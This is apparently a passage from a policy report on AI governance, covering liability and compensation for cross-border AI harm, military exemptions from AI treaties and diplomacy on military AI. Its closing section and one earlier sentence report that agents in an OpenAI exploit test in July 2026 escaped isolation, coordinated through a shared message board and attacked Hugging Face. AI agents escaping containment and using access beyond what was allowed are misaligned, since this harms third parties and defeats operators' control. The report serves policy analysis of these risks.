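An AI treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by allowing secret evidence to start an inspection but not to prove a violation on its own. If a spy reports 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, inspectors can go and count them. Both governments can then argue about the count without anyone revealing the source. This would fail if the owner moved the chips first, so the panel would also need the power to draw conclusions from a refusal to admit inspectors or from an unexplained convoy of lorries the night before.

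## Paying for harm that crosses borders

A ruling that a state or company broke the rules helps the victims only if someone also has to pay them. Compensation is the only function missing from all three scholarly typologies.

Suppose an American developer's model disables the computers of a hospital in Kenya, and the hospital spends $5 million on repairs and on moving its patients. There are two legal routes to recovering that money, and both could fail. Under *state responsibility*, Kenya would claim from the United States for breaking an international obligation. Under *civil liability*, the hospital would claim from the developer.

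### When a government has to pay

Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. A private developer's conduct is not normally attributable to its government, so if an American developer's AI system caused harm in Kenya, Kenya would have to base its claim on something the American government itself did or failed to do.

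The most likely complaint is that a government failed to exercise *due diligence*, the reasonable care it must take to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries. The ICJ applied this duty to climate change in July 2025. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the court's opinion that a state may be responsible for not taking "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private companies' emissions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI, based on the right to life. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that states can be responsible for serious environmental harm to people abroad, and the paper argues that the same principle covers threats from AI development, which is reasonable but still an argument by analogy.

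In 1994 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, adopted a list of what a careful government would do about hazardous activities. It included authorising the activity in advance, assessing the risk, passing suitable laws, and informing and consulting the states in danger. By that standard, a government that let a developer release a model with known hacking abilities and no safety tests would look careless. A government that required good tests would probably have a defence even if the tests missed the flaw, and the hospital would then get no compensation.

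Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, describes how the International Law Commission struggled to decide what a state must know about a risk to be accountable for it. A 1989 draft required that the state "knew or had means of knowing" about the risk. A later version presumed that it knew. Developing countries objected because they often couldn't find out much about plants that foreign multinationals ran on their territory. Applied to AI, the 1989 version could reward governments for not testing models, and the later one would be harsh on a country that merely hosts a foreign company's data centre.

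Kenya might prove a breach by the United States and still receive no money. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* explains that, in the ICJ's view, a claimant can establish responsibility without proving causation but needs a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link to obtain reparation. Kenya would have to show that better American regulation would have prevented this failure. It would also need a court or tribunal whose jurisdiction the United States had accepted.

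Governments have occasionally paid for damage caused by private polluters. Fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington state in the 1920s and 1930s, and Canada paid the United States a total of $428,000. But Canada had agreed to arbitration, and there was only one large smelter nearby, so the cause was fairly easy to establish.

### Suing the developer

The hospital might do better against the developer. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, thinks governments can deal with many ordinary AI problems by making sure existing human rights and product liability laws apply. He adds that an AI system's actions must remain traceable to a person, company or state.

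The first difficulty is often tracing the harm to its source. The hospital would need to know which model caused the failure and whether the fault lay with the developer, the company that adapted the model or the hospital's own staff. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's records. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's openly available Llama models. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. The local company may also have less money than Meta.

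Next, the hospital has to find a court that will hear the case. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, India sued the American parent company in New York. The court sent the case to India in 1986. The government claimed more than $3 billion there and settled for $470 million in 1989.

If the hospital sued in Kenya instead and won, it would probably need an American court to enforce the judgment, because the developer may own nothing in Kenya. A small claim may not be worth the effort. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The case raised difficult questions about jurisdiction and which country's law applied, and it never went ahead.

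Finally, the developer may be too poor to pay, which lawyers call being *judgment-proof*. A frontier developer could easily pay the $5 million, but one flawed model could disable thousands of hospitals on the same day, leaving the victims to compete for whatever money the company had left.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims for AI-related harm easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect EU governments and the European Parliament to agree.

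Victims in Europe still have the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It has its own presumptions for technically complex cases, and lets victims claim from an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury or property damage, so the hospital could not use it to recover its $5 million, though an injured patient could claim.

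### Payment without proof of fault

In 1978, the International Law Commission began to treat harm from lawful but dangerous activities separately from state responsibility. One of its rapporteurs first wanted the state to pay even without fault. Others objected that the activities were lawful, so in the 1990s he proposed that the state should be responsible for failures of due diligence and the operator should be liable for the harm, without proof of fault.

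The International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) make the operator liable without fault and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, the industry also sets up a national fund. If there still isn't enough money, the state where the activity takes place should make more available. That state should also give foreign victims remedies as prompt and effective as those it gives local victims.

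These principles are not a treaty, and they would need changes to fit AI. They define the operator as whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the incident happens. If a Californian company trains a model, an Irish data centre runs it and a Brazilian bank uses it, any of the three could be the operator. The definition is even harder to apply when an AI agent does something nobody instructed it to do. The principles cover damage to people, property and the environment, but they may not cover lost data or a week of lost business.

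Three sets of treaties deal with these problems in narrower fields.

### Nuclear power puts everything on the operator

The nuclear liability conventions make a reactor's operator liable even if it was not at fault, and bar claims against anyone else, including the company that built the reactor. *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, an explanatory text from the IAEA, gives two reasons for this *channelling* of liability. Victims don't have to work out which of many companies was to blame, and suppliers don't each need their own insurance, so insurers can concentrate their limited capacity on the operator. Courts in a single country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims, which makes it easier to share compensation fairly.

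In exchange, the conventions allow limits on the amount of liability and on the time for making claims. The 1997 rules require a state to make at least 300 million *special drawing rights* (SDR) available. An SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, was worth about $1.33 in March 2025. With enough member states, an international fund could add roughly another 300 million SDR, half of it reserved for damage outside the country where the accident happened. States that generate nuclear power provide more than 90% of the fund's contributions.

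In the European version, as Tran describes it, operators need at least €700 million of cover, national funds add €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. Claims generally expire after 10 years for property damage and after 30 for personal injury, because cancers can take decades to appear. Germany and Austria objected to channelling during the negotiations, partly because a careless supplier would escape liability.

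The Chernobyl accident in 1986 showed how little these rules help if the country with the reactor has not joined the liability conventions. The accident caused damage in several neighbouring countries and beyond (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019), but the Soviet Union had not joined, so foreign victims had no treaty claim. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* considered the Canadian smelter and other precedents but thought the chances of recovering damages were slim. They had some hope that Moscow might pay to improve its image. It did not, and governments such as West Germany's and Britain's compensated their own farmers.

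Twenty years after Chernobyl, the main nuclear states had still not joined the liability treaties, and the Nuclear Energy Agency considered their absence a clear disincentive for other countries to join. An AI convention without the United States and China would have an even larger gap, because so few countries have frontier developers.

### In space, the state pays

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes the launching state pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. The state is also liable for private launches from its territory, so victims can be compensated even if the launch company is bankrupt. The victim's government brings the claim through diplomatic channels, so victims don't have to sue in a foreign court.

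Governments have tested the convention only lightly. In January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. In 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, even though there was almost no doubt about who owned the debris.

The United States and China both belong to the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which shows that the two leading AI powers can accept liability for what their companies do. But nearly all launches in 1972 were government launches, so accepting liability for private ones seemed to add little. A similar convention for AI would cover products that private companies sell to hundreds of millions of people. Governments would also find it harder to agree on whose AI model had caused damage than on whose space object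 had.

### How oil spills fill the gap in layers

The oil regime has been used the most in practice. IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) sets out the rules for spills from tankers. The registered owner is liable even when not at fault, and needs insurance for any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, in the courts of the country where the damage occurred. This suits foreign victims much better than the nuclear rule, under which they must usually sue in the country with the reactor.

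The limit on the owner's liability rises with the size of the ship, from 4.51 million SDR for small tankers to 89.77 million for those of 140,000 tons or more. Owners lose this protection if they caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. If the owner's payment does not cover the damage, the 1992 Fund pays more, up to a combined total of 203 million SDR. In states that have joined the optional Supplementary Fund, the total can reach 750 million.

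Suppose a very large tanker causes 1 billion SDR of damage in a country that belongs to all three layers.

| Layer | Who pays for oil | Share of 1 billion SDR | Who might pay for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shipowner, through its insurer | 89.77 million | Developer, through its insurer |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea | 113.23 million | Owners of AI chips or large users of AI |
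| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in member states | 547 million | The same companies in states that want more cover |
| Nobody | Victims or their governments | 250 million | Victims or their governments |

If the victims share the shortfall equally, each gets 75% of what they lost. The payout depends on which agreements their country has joined. By March 2025, 145 states had joined the liability convention and 122 had joined the 1992 Fund, but only 33 had joined the Supplementary Fund. In a country that had joined only the first two, the same spill would leave 797 million SDR unpaid.

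The shares in the table also change under a voluntary agreement in which shipowners reimburse half of whatever the Supplementary Fund pays, which here would be 273.5 million SDR. Shipowners would then bear a total of about 363 million SDR, and oil receivers about 387 million. The third layer is untested, though, because no spill has ever required it.

The 1992 Fund's levies are modest for the companies that pay them. According to IOPC Funds (2023), more than 420 oil receivers finance the fund, each receiving over 150,000 tonnes in a year. The levies for 2024, including those for three particular spills, came to £63 million, or about four pence per tonne of oil. The fund collects most of the money for a large spill after it happens, so it doesn't need to estimate the cost in advance.

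### Who would fill the layers for AI

For the first layer, a treaty would have to choose who is liable, as the shipowner is for oil spills. Trout (2024), discussed below, chooses the developer of the frontier model, but Tran thinks it may be practically infeasible to find the right company to hold liable, because responsibility in AI is spread among many. Making the deployer liable would be a heavy burden for start-ups in poorer countries, which can't do much about flaws in a model they didn't train. The developer is the better choice for flaws in the model itself, but it would be harsh to make a developer pay every time a bank causes harm by giving the model access to accounts without safeguards. As in the oil regime, the developer could pay first and then recover money from a careless deployer.

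The companies that pay for the second layer should benefit from the risky activity and be easy to count. Owners of AI chips are one possibility. If they had to pay the 547 million SDR in the table, or about $727 million, and together owned four million H100s, the cost would be around $180 per chip, or 0.6% of a $30,000 price. Governments could count the chips using the register that inspectors would need anyway. A laboratory that uses its chips only to forecast the weather could reasonably object. A levy on revenue from frontier models might therefore be fairer, although companies can move revenue between countries more easily than data centres.

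A fund would also help with tracing. Claimants to the 1992 Fund must show that a tanker caused the pollution, but not which one. An AI fund could pay the Kenyan hospital once it had shown that an AI system disabled its computers, and the fund's own engineers could then try to find out whose system it was. This would encourage false claims, since software fails for many ordinary reasons and its failures leave less obvious evidence than an oil spill does.

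If governments supplied the last layer, taxpayers would cover losses from a business whose profits go to others. Tran compares this with the no-fault compensation scheme that the WHO and its partners set up for COVID-19 vaccines. People with serious side effects, including those in countries with weak courts, could claim without suing. Most people accepted public involvement because vaccination protected everyone. Tran thinks the case for public involvement is weaker for commercial AI, except where the government runs a system, shares in its development or otherwise benefits directly.

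AI negotiators could also copy the oil regime's rule that tankers need an insurance certificate to enter a member state's ports, even if they fly the flag of a non-member. A group of countries could require developers to prove they are insured before selling models there, whether or not the developer's own government had joined. This would give large markets some influence over American and Chinese companies. It wouldn't work for weights that anyone can download, or for a model that reaches a country only through an attack on that country. The oil conventions also exclude damage from war and from warships, and armed forces would no doubt ask for the same exception for AI.

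### Insurance before a disaster, punishment after a near miss

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes nuclear-style rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, even if it was not at fault, and would have to buy insurance. A treaty or law could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of failure or the target, such as a power grid.

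One argument for compulsory insurance is the *winner's curse*, in which the fastest-moving developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A large premium would make them pay for the risk now, whatever they believe about it. Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. American nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and one mutual insurer requires its members to join an industry safety institute. That institute once helped to remove a utility's senior managers by telling the board and the regulator that the managers had ignored warnings.

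Trout doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation, but his optimism about it depends on insurers learning to judge AI risks without much accident history. He expects them to model the causes of accidents instead, as they did for nuclear reactors. But a developer may replace its best model within months, while a reactor changes little from year to year. Insurers have begun to sell cover for smaller losses, such as those from chatbot errors, where they can identify the victims and measure the damage. Covering a failure that hits every customer at once would be much harder.

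Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, addresses catastrophes too large to insure in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes *punitive damages*, which are payments on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For example, if a certain kind of failure caused 1,000 small accidents for every $1 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $1 billion to the award for each small accident. Developers would then pay for the catastrophe in instalments before it happened.

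This gives developers a strong reason to prevent near misses, but also a reason to hide them. Courts would have to estimate how many small accidents there are per catastrophe, which nobody knows. American courts rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. For the hospital's $5 million, that limit would be $45 million, far short of $1 billion. Courts in many other countries refuse to enforce foreign punitive awards.

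### What a cap does to safety

A company can't lose more than it owns, so even unlimited liability has a limit in practice. The yearly bill it can expect is:

expected bill = p × the smaller of L and A

Suppose a company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $500 billion in damage, and the most it can pay is $20 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $20 million. A safety measure that costs $80 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $250 million a year and the company only $10 million. A company that considered only its finances wouldn't adopt it.

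Now suppose the law caps liability at $200 billion and requires insurance up to that amount. A fair premium would be $200 million a year, and the same measure would cut it by $100 million, so the company would adopt it. A high cap with insurance can therefore make a company more careful than unlimited liability without insurance, provided the insurer can tell that the measure works. But because of the cap, the company would not adopt the measure if it cost $150 million, even though it would be worth that to the public. Trout argues that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably reduce AI development and do little to make developers more careful, although he offers no measurements for AI.

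It is unclear who would sell that much insurance. American nuclear operators can draw on about $16 billion for a single accident, but they would collect most of it from one another afterwards. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Tran notes, operators at first had to buy only about $50–65 million of private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed compensation beyond that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the act's cap on liability as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Such a cap reflects what insurers can offer more than how much damage a reactor could do. Congress also wanted to persuade companies to build reactors, but that is a weaker reason to protect AI developers that are already investing heavily.

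The public can end up paying even when liability has no cap. Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant needed government support to pay victims of the 2011 accident. Those payments have passed 10 trillion yen, roughly 40 times the €1.5 billion available under the European nuclear conventions.

A national cap shifts some of the risk from a company to taxpayers, who may share in the benefits and can vote against the cap. When harm crosses borders, the risk falls on people who can do neither. If an American cap left the Kenyan hospital with half its bill, Kenyan taxpayers would in effect subsidise an American developer. An AI convention should therefore reserve part of its fund for foreign victims, as the 1997 nuclear fund does. It should also remove the cap for reckless developers, as the oil convention does for shipowners, and this would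 clearly include a developer that released a model after ignoring a failed safety test.

### Harm that money cannot undo

Compensation works best when there are identifiable victims and measurable losses. Tran points out that AI may also cause slow, widespread harm, such as biased decisions that change social norms or a decline in the reliability of public information. Courts could not easily determine who had lost what, and a ten-year time limit might expire before anyone noticed the harm.

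Other losses are sudden but permanent. Money can support the families of people who die, but it can't bring those people back or undo the theft of model weights. For environmental damage, the oil regime pays only for lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration efforts, not for the value of nature itself. If restoration is impossible, the payment may be small even though the loss is total. After human extinction, there would be no claimants and no court, so liability could help only by changing what companies do beforehand. But a company has little reason to fear liability for a disaster it doesn't expect to survive.

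When harm is irreversible, money spent on preventing it is worth more than compensation afterwards. The oil and nuclear conventions cover the cost of reasonable preventive measures against a grave and imminent threat, even if no oil or radiation escapes. An AI fund with the same rule could reimburse a hospital that disconnected its computers after a warning, or a cloud company that shut down servers to stop an agent from spreading. Organizations like these would then have less reason to wait for proof that the danger was real.

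## Armed forces and military AI

Like the oil conventions, which exempt warships, most laws and treaties on AI leave out armed forces, and so do some of the older agreements that serve as models for an AI body. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. An airliner's safety certificate is still useful if military aircraft don't follow civil aviation rules. But a treaty that limits AI training may achieve very little if a government can train any model it likes in a military data centre.

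### The exemptions clause by clause

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a defence ministry or a private contractor. The European Commission's proposal had mentioned only military purposes, according to ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The legal blog Verfassungsblog reports that negotiators agreed on the wider wording in the final stages of their talks.

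The EU AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses depends on purpose, so the same software can be exempt in one use and covered in another. Under Recital 24, a company that sells an image-recognition system to hospitals and to an army must comply with the Act, but the army's own use is exempt. If the army later lends the police a system built only for military purposes, the police must make sure that it complies. Verfassungsblog points out that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which isn't.

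The EU AI Act's military exemption mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, which have separate rules. A developer that sells a frontier model in Europe therefore still seems to be bound by those rules, even if an army is one of its customers. However, the Act also excludes research, testing and development before release, so it would probably never apply to a defence ministry that trained a large model and kept it for its own use.

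The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Under Article 3, members don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". That is a little strong, because the activities must still be consistent with human rights law and respect democratic institutions, as the European Commission (2025) notes.

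Article 3 also excludes national defence, but without those conditions. The Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside the organisation's work, so the drafters could not have covered armies.

The UN's advisory body of experts also had a civilian mandate. When the General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, it limited both to the "non-military domain".

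Two of the usual precedents contain older exemptions. One is in Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, which applies the aviation rules only to civil aircraft and treats aircraft in military, customs and police services as state aircraft. State aircraft still need permission to fly over another country, and governments' rules for them must show "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The state must inform the IAEA, promise not to use the material for weapons, and agree with the agency on when the exemption begins and ends. It must also keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no right to approve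 the military activity or to see classified information about it. No state had used the paragraph by 2025, although Australia and Brazil had begun to discuss it with the agency for their planned nuclear-powered submarines.

### What an exempt data centre could hide

Armed forces and civilian customers use much of the same AI. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell to the public. An H100 chip works the same way on an army base as in a university, and the same data centre can serve both an army and a bank.

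Suppose a country has a million H100s, of which 20% are in exempt military sites, and inspectors check the other 800,000 perfectly. This looks like 80% protection, but that would be true only if a violator picked its site at random. A government planning a forbidden training run would choose an exempt site, where the inspectors' chance of detecting it is zero. For a violator who knows how good the checks are, the general rule is:

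chance of detection = the smaller of d_civilian and d_military

Here d_civilian and d_military are the chances that inspectors would detect a run at each kind of site. If d_military is zero, raising d_civilian from 90% to 99% leaves the overall chance of detection at zero. Even a crude check that works 30% of the time at military sites would raise it to 30%.

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so exempting even a small share of the total can be a problem. The table shows how long an exempt site would need to complete training runs of two sizes, assuming its H100s achieve 40% of their peak speed.

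| Exempt H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 8 years |

A military exemption would undermine a low limit on training runs much more easily than a high one. With an exemption for 1,000 chips, a government could complete a run that breaks the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP limit within a month. The same exemption would hardly affect a ban on runs of 10^26 FLOP.

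The exempt share could also grow after the treaty took effect. A government could reclassify a commercial data centre as military, or invite a company to train its next model on an army base. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they came to understand what superintelligence would mean for their power. A military exemption would let them do so without breaking the treaty.

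Other governments would still have some information about exempt sites. Satellites can spot a large site whoever owns it, and a chip register could record how many chips each army had bought. Governments could use this evidence to estimate a rough upper limit on what a site could do, but it wouldn't show them what the site had done.

### Inspectors on military bases

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments sometimes let international inspectors into military facilities. It bans chemical weapons outright, so an exemption for armed forces would have defeated its purpose. Most of the stockpiles were in military depots, and OPCW inspectors monitored their destruction there. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition in July 2023, at an army depot in Kentucky.

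The convention also allows some military research, since armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test equipment such as gas masks and antidotes. A member state may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical and protective purposes combined. It must declare any facility that makes these chemicals for protective purposes and open it to inspectors. An AI treaty could similarly let armed forces use existing models and train small ones on registered chips, under the same limits as everyone else.

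Challenge inspections can reach any place under the accused state's control, including undeclared military sites. The accused state can protect its secrets through managed access. It must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Both rules would need changes for AI. In 108 hours, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP with more than a day to spare. The protective measures that the convention permits also include logging off computers and turning off instruments that display data. This hides little that inspectors need at a chemical depot, because they can still take samples, but at a data centre the computers may hold most of the evidence.

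The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mixed record. In September 2017, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later, someone in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a type of nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Inspecting declared military sites therefore may not reveal everything a government has.

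Military AI also differs politically from chemical weapons. Governments let inspectors into chemical depots after deciding to give up the weapons inside. They are now expanding their use of military AI, so they would be letting inspectors into facilities they expect to rely on in a war.

### The case for leaving armed forces out

Secrecy is a stronger reason for excluding data centres than for excluding chemical depots. A military data centre may process intercepted messages, target lists and war plans. Even measurements that reveal none of this could help an enemy, since a sudden rise in power use might show that an operation was about to begin. Managed access can hide a document or a room from inspectors, but hiding a data centre's level of activity is harder when they are there to measure it.

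Excluding armed forces can also make civilian rules much quicker to agree on. The Council of Europe's negotiators took about two years to write their convention, and the United States and Israel signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Both countries opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, after more than a decade of talks. They probably would not have signed the convention if it had covered armed forces. The comparison is imperfect because the convention is also fairly lenient in other ways, such as letting each state decide how to deal with private companies.

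EU AI Act negotiators justified its military exemption partly on the grounds that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. Many civilian AI rules would also make little sense in combat. A rule that people be told when an AI system has helped to assess them can work for a bank's loan customers, but an army can't be expected to notify an enemy tank crew that an AI system has identified them.

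Civilian rules can improve military AI indirectly. An army that buys a commercial model benefits from the tests the developer had to run before selling it to civilian customers. Civil aviation partly supports this argument. ICAO became nearly universal without authority over military aircraft, and many air forces follow civil procedures when they share airspace with airliners.

These are good reasons to exclude armed forces from rules on consumer safety, discrimination or the labelling of AI-generated images. They are much weaker reasons to exempt them from a limit on training, because a dangerous model is no safer when an armed force trains it. A military model could escape from a test as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, and other governments would probably hear about it later.

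Secrecy can increase the demand for inspections. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If both had exempt sites, each would have reason to use its own in case the other was already doing so. Voluntary chip registration would not solve this, because even willing participants would not trust one another.

The argument about speed also depends on governments returning to the military question later. They may not, especially if the civilian treaty makes the problem look solved. But if neither the United States nor China signed a treaty that covers armed forces, that treaty would not limit their AI training either.

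### Three ways to deal with military sites

Treaty drafters could cover military sites fully, exempt them in return for limited assurances, or leave them to a separate agreement between the main military powers.

| Design | What inspectors learn about military chips | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Number, location and type of use | Chemical Weapons Convention | Major powers may refuse to join |
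| Exemption with limited assurance | Number and location, plus a promise about use | Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement | The promise is hard to check |
| Separate military agreement | Whatever the powers agree to show each other | New START | Other countries have to trust them |

The MIRI draft comes close to full coverage, with a 16-chip limit and somewhat looser access rules for sensitive sites. It is the only one of the three designs that could enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP everywhere, but it is also the hardest for governments to accept, because each would have to let its main rival check its military computing.

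A limited exemption could be modeled on paragraph 14. A government would tell the agency how many chips it was moving to a military site and for how long, and promise not to train a forbidden model there. The treaty would cap the number of exempt chips. If a model later left the site for civilian use, the government would have to show that the model met the normal rules, much as the EU AI Act requires for military systems that are later put to civilian use.

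The promise would be harder to check than its nuclear equivalent. The IAEA can measure returned reactor fuel, but returned chips look much the same whatever they have computed. Scher and colleagues' low-bandwidth cables could help by hindering training while still letting the army run finished models, which may be what it needs most. Inspectors could check the cables while the computers were off, so they would learn about the wiring but not the data. This would work only if inspectors could return often enough to prevent the owner from swapping the cables, and if new training methods didn't make slow connections sufficient for training.

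New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, is a precedent for a separate agreement. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's military sites, including missile, submarine and bomber bases. Rival armed forces can evidently accept inspections on equal terms. But the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. China has never accepted comparable inspections of its nuclear forces.

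A broader civilian treaty could be combined with a separate agreement between the United States and China on military data centres. The two countries would inspect each other's sites and tell the civilian agency only whether they were satisfied. Other countries would have to trust two governments that might both prefer to overlook violations. Those countries might still choose this over a blanket military exemption, under which nobody would inspect the sites.

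### Military diplomacy so far

Governments discuss military AI mostly in separate meetings from other AI issues. Chesterman observes that different communities of experts debate civilian AI, military AI and the risks of advanced AI. The military discussion produced the first efforts at global regulation. Campaigners founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons in 2013.

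The broadest of these meetings are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. About as many endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. The United States and China did not sign. Support fell as the texts became more specific, although American policy had also changed by then.

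The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the Hague summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states commit to testing military AI, reviewing whether its use would be lawful, and keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

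The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons. One from December 2024 affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, including development, but sets no limits on training. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons that urged governments to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, reported. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an agreement.

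The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties make all decisions by consensus. An earlier mandate, recorded in a United Nations (2025) document, required a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed states to work on the content while they disagreed about whether it should be binding. The group's chair told a United Nations committee preparing for the CCW's review conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

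The review conference, held only every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

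The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, a word chosen because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The expert group will develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

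The experts can now write a whole instrument instead of a list of elements, which is progress. But any party can still block the result in 2028, and the countries most reluctant to accept binding rules include some that already have the technology. Some observers therefore suggest negotiating outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those efforts produced strong treaties fairly quickly, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

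Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would leave most of the problem of exempt data centres unsolved. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines these weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". That definition doesn't cover a military data centre that trains a frontier model for hacking, intelligence analysis or AI research, and civilian treaties would exempt the data centre because an army runs it.

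## AI agents that act beyond their operators' instructions

The typologies assign duties to states and companies and propose controls on technologies such as chips. This works best when somebody chooses each harmful act, or at least knows about it, as when an army decides to train a forbidden model in its own data centre. But an AI agent chooses its own steps, so it can break into a foreign computer without any government, company or person deciding that it should, and its operator may learn of the intrusion only afterwards. An agent can reach computers in almost any country from wherever it runs, and a developer can start thousands of copies that influence one another.

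### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must retrieve hidden data by exploiting a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

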